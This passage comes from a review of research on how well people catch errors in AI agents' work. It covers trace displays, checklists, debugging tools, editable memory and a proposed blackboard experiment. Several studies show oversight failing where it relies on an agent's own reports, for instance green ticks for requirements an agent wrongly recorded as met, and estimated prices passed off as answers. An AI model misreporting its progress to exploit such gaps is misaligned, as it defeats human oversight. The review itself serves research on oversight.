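The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone, so its price was much too high. People who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than people who couldn't, even though the bathroom figure was on their screens. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

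Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest information overload as the main cause. People busy with the model's numbers may not notice that an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. Another possible cause is that participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own. Those who could see the model's workings guessed its high prediction more accurately, which may have raised their own estimates.

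In the third experiment, people guessed every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing its workings disappeared. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and the disadvantage returned, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. The disadvantage largely disappeared again when a message warned people about the unusual combination of rooms. That result is consistent with information overload, but the message also showed people where to look, which would probably help whatever the cause of their inattention.

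The researchers had found their trick apartment by reading the model. They saw that it gave too much weight to extra bathrooms, so they could predict which apartments it would misprice. Transparency therefore helped the researchers find weaknesses in the model, but it hindered the participants, who were pricing one apartment after another. An engineer reviewing a system's rules is more like the researchers, and an operator approving its decisions is more like the participants.

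### Changing the layout

The way a program displays its reasoning can also affect how many errors people find. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 undergraduates solutions to school mathematics problems, most of which contained a planted error. Each student saw one of four displays of the same kind of reasoning:

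| Display | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph linking each value to the next | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The second column needs some caution because each student judged nine wrong solutions and one right one, so someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent. The figures for finding the faulty step are more convincing, because a student couldn't score well by always giving the same answer. The differences in time between plain text and the other displays were not statistically significant.

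Like a set of dependency records, the graph shows which values a result came from. But all three alternatives also added a summary of the problem and colour-coded its variables, and the differences between them were not significant, so the graph's links may have contributed little. The solutions were also only four to seven steps long, while an agent's log can run to thousands of words.

### Checking an agent's work

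*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of longer traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one. Three people noticed this, but none of them got the correct answer.

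The second study compared three kinds of summary of the agent's work. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent when shown a written account linked to evidence, and 65 percent when shown a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The study used different tasks for each kind of summary, so these figures are only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried it out properly.

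For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this display with the ordinary one:

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The checklist saved time but did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and it made people more confident in their mistakes. One likely reason is that it relied on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. A false entry on a blackboard could mislead people in the same way, especially if the display made it look official.

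People can also miss errors when they have everything they need to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants could read and run the code, and they knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

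Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so the figures don't show how much longer people need to look. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

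A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. People fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task whose checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that an occasional failure won't keep people alert through a long series of correct results.

Better displays may help most when people are looking for faults. In *DiLLS* (2026), 12 developers had 20 minutes to diagnose each failed run by a team of language-model agents. They reported an average of 2.25 problems from the raw logs and 3.67 from layered summaries of the team's plans, actions and individual operations. The summaries were especially useful for finding bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to spot in a long list of messages.

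The study had no agreed list of the real problems, so some of the extra reports may have been wrong. With the summaries, all three people who examined a run agreed on 58 percent of the problems, compared with 20 percent with the raw logs. The higher agreement could mean they were right, or that they all looked in the same places because of the summaries. The status labels were based partly on the agents' own reports of their progress. Average confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.5 out of 5.

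*AgentGUI* (2026) tested eight people with questions about agents' runs that had known answers. They answered 93 percent correctly with the paper's interface and 80 percent with an ordinary one. Part of the gap came from a very low score on one type of question with the ordinary interface. The questions mostly tested whether people could find out what an agent had done, which is necessary for an audit but easier than judging whether the agent should have done it.

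### Editing a step and running it again

An auditor who suspects that a particular message caused an error can test this by changing the message and seeing what happens. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) introduces AGDebugger, a tool for doing this. AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before each message, so a user can return to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. The original run remains available for comparison.

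The tool restores the agent's state only approximately. For an agent that browses the web, it saves the page's address and scroll position, but not everything running inside the page. A language model's output also varies from run to run, so a different result after an edit doesn't prove that the edit caused it.

Epperson and colleagues first asked six people to find the errors in two failed runs. One run had 71 messages and the other 90, and each had more than 6,000 words. People had 15 minutes per run, and used the full tool for one and a version without editing for the other. They described the errors equally well with both versions. They read for about 10 minutes before their first edit, which left little time for experiments to improve the diagnosis.

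Eight other people then received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the correct answer. They gave more specific instructions, simplified requests and changed the plan, but only two succeeded. Participants rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5, and said it helped them understand why the agents were failing. These results support editing more as a way to investigate a fault than as a quick way to repair it.

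A successful repair may be luck. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports an automated experiment on failed runs from three agent frameworks. Rerunning the whole task without guidance repaired 4 to 9 percent of them, while intervening at a suspicious step repaired 16 to 25 percent. If each new attempt had a 9 percent chance of success, someone who made five useless edits would still have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing the right answer. Epperson and colleagues chose tasks on which their agents consistently failed, so luck is a less likely explanation for their two successes.

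### When people can edit the memory

The closest human experiment on an editable store involves a coding agent's memory. In *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 132 people worked on two software projects with the same agent and one of three kinds of memory. After each session, they rated how closely the stored entries matched what they wanted the agent to remember.

| Memory | How people could correct it | Average match |
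|---|---|---|
| Automatic | By asking the agent to change it | 77.6% |
| Shared text file | By editing it directly or asking the agent | 66.2% |
| MemoSync | By reviewing proposed entries and editing or limiting them | 88.0% |

The text file had the lowest average, even though people could read and edit it. The researchers think people lost track of its contents as it grew. MemoSync asked people to approve entries the agent proposed and showed which entries the agent was using. People with MemoSync checked and changed the memory more often without reporting a heavier workload, and their software also scored higher.

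So being able to edit a store may help little unless something prompts people to look at it at the right time. However, the experiment contained no planted errors. It measured how well the memory matched what people wanted the agent to remember, which could include false information.

### What a direct test would need

No published experiment appears to compare how well people find and repair the same planted errors in systems with and without an explicit knowledge store. An older study of expert systems may have done so, but recent work has tested only parts of the question. Zhou and colleagues planted errors and measured how well people detected and located them, but varied only the display. Dissanayake and colleagues measured how well people repaired errors, but all participants used the same kind of system.

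A direct test could compare two versions of an agent team with the same models, instructions and tasks. The agents would communicate through a blackboard in one version and by direct messages in the other. Both versions would have to save everything each agent read and wrote. Otherwise the blackboard version might do better only because it kept better records, since automated judges also find more faults when they have the agents' inputs.

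The researchers would then plant several kinds of fault, because a store should help with some more than others. For a team that looks after the water pump, they might choose these:

| Planted fault | Example | What the blackboard would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | A stuck gauge reports low pressure | The false reading and, with provenance, its source |
| Missing fact | No agent mentions that the gauge is new | Nothing to show that something is missing |
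| Bad inference | A model wrongly concludes that there is a leak | The conclusion and any reasons the model wrote down |
| Bad control heuristic | The team closes the valve before testing the gauge | The order of the steps, but not necessarily the reason for it |

*PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers could plant such faults on a large scale. The team inserted 200 faults of each type into three kinds of blackboard. A plain blackboard accepted 68 percent of unauthorised changes and 70 percent of false claims. The PatchBoard system, which checks the format of every entry and whether its author has permission to make it, accepted none of the unauthorised changes but still accepted 43 percent of the false claims. No people took part, but the result suggests a human test should concentrate on false claims, since software can already block many format and permission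 faults.

About half of the runs should be correct, so that people gain nothing by calling everything wrong. The researchers should then measure three things separately:

- *Detection*: whether people recognise a faulty run, and how often they reject a correct one.
- *Location*: whether they name the right agent, entry or heuristic. In *AgentStepper* (2026), participants had 12 minutes to identify a bug in an agent program, and the researchers marked each answer right or wrong.
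- *Repair*: whether the corrected system succeeds on the original case and on similar ones, without failing on cases it used to get right. The researchers should compare its success rate with that of the unrepaired system over the same number of runs.

Studies should also record how long people take and how confident they are, because a display can save time while making people more confident in their mistakes. Participants should include both people who would maintain such a system and those who would only approve its decisions.

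A test of whether a blackboard helps people locate faults would need to be fairly large. Suppose 40 percent of people could locate a fault without a blackboard and 60 percent could with one. If each person looked for one fault, researchers would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level. They would need fewer people if each looked for several faults, but the human studies of agents' runs and code described here had only 8 to 36 participants.
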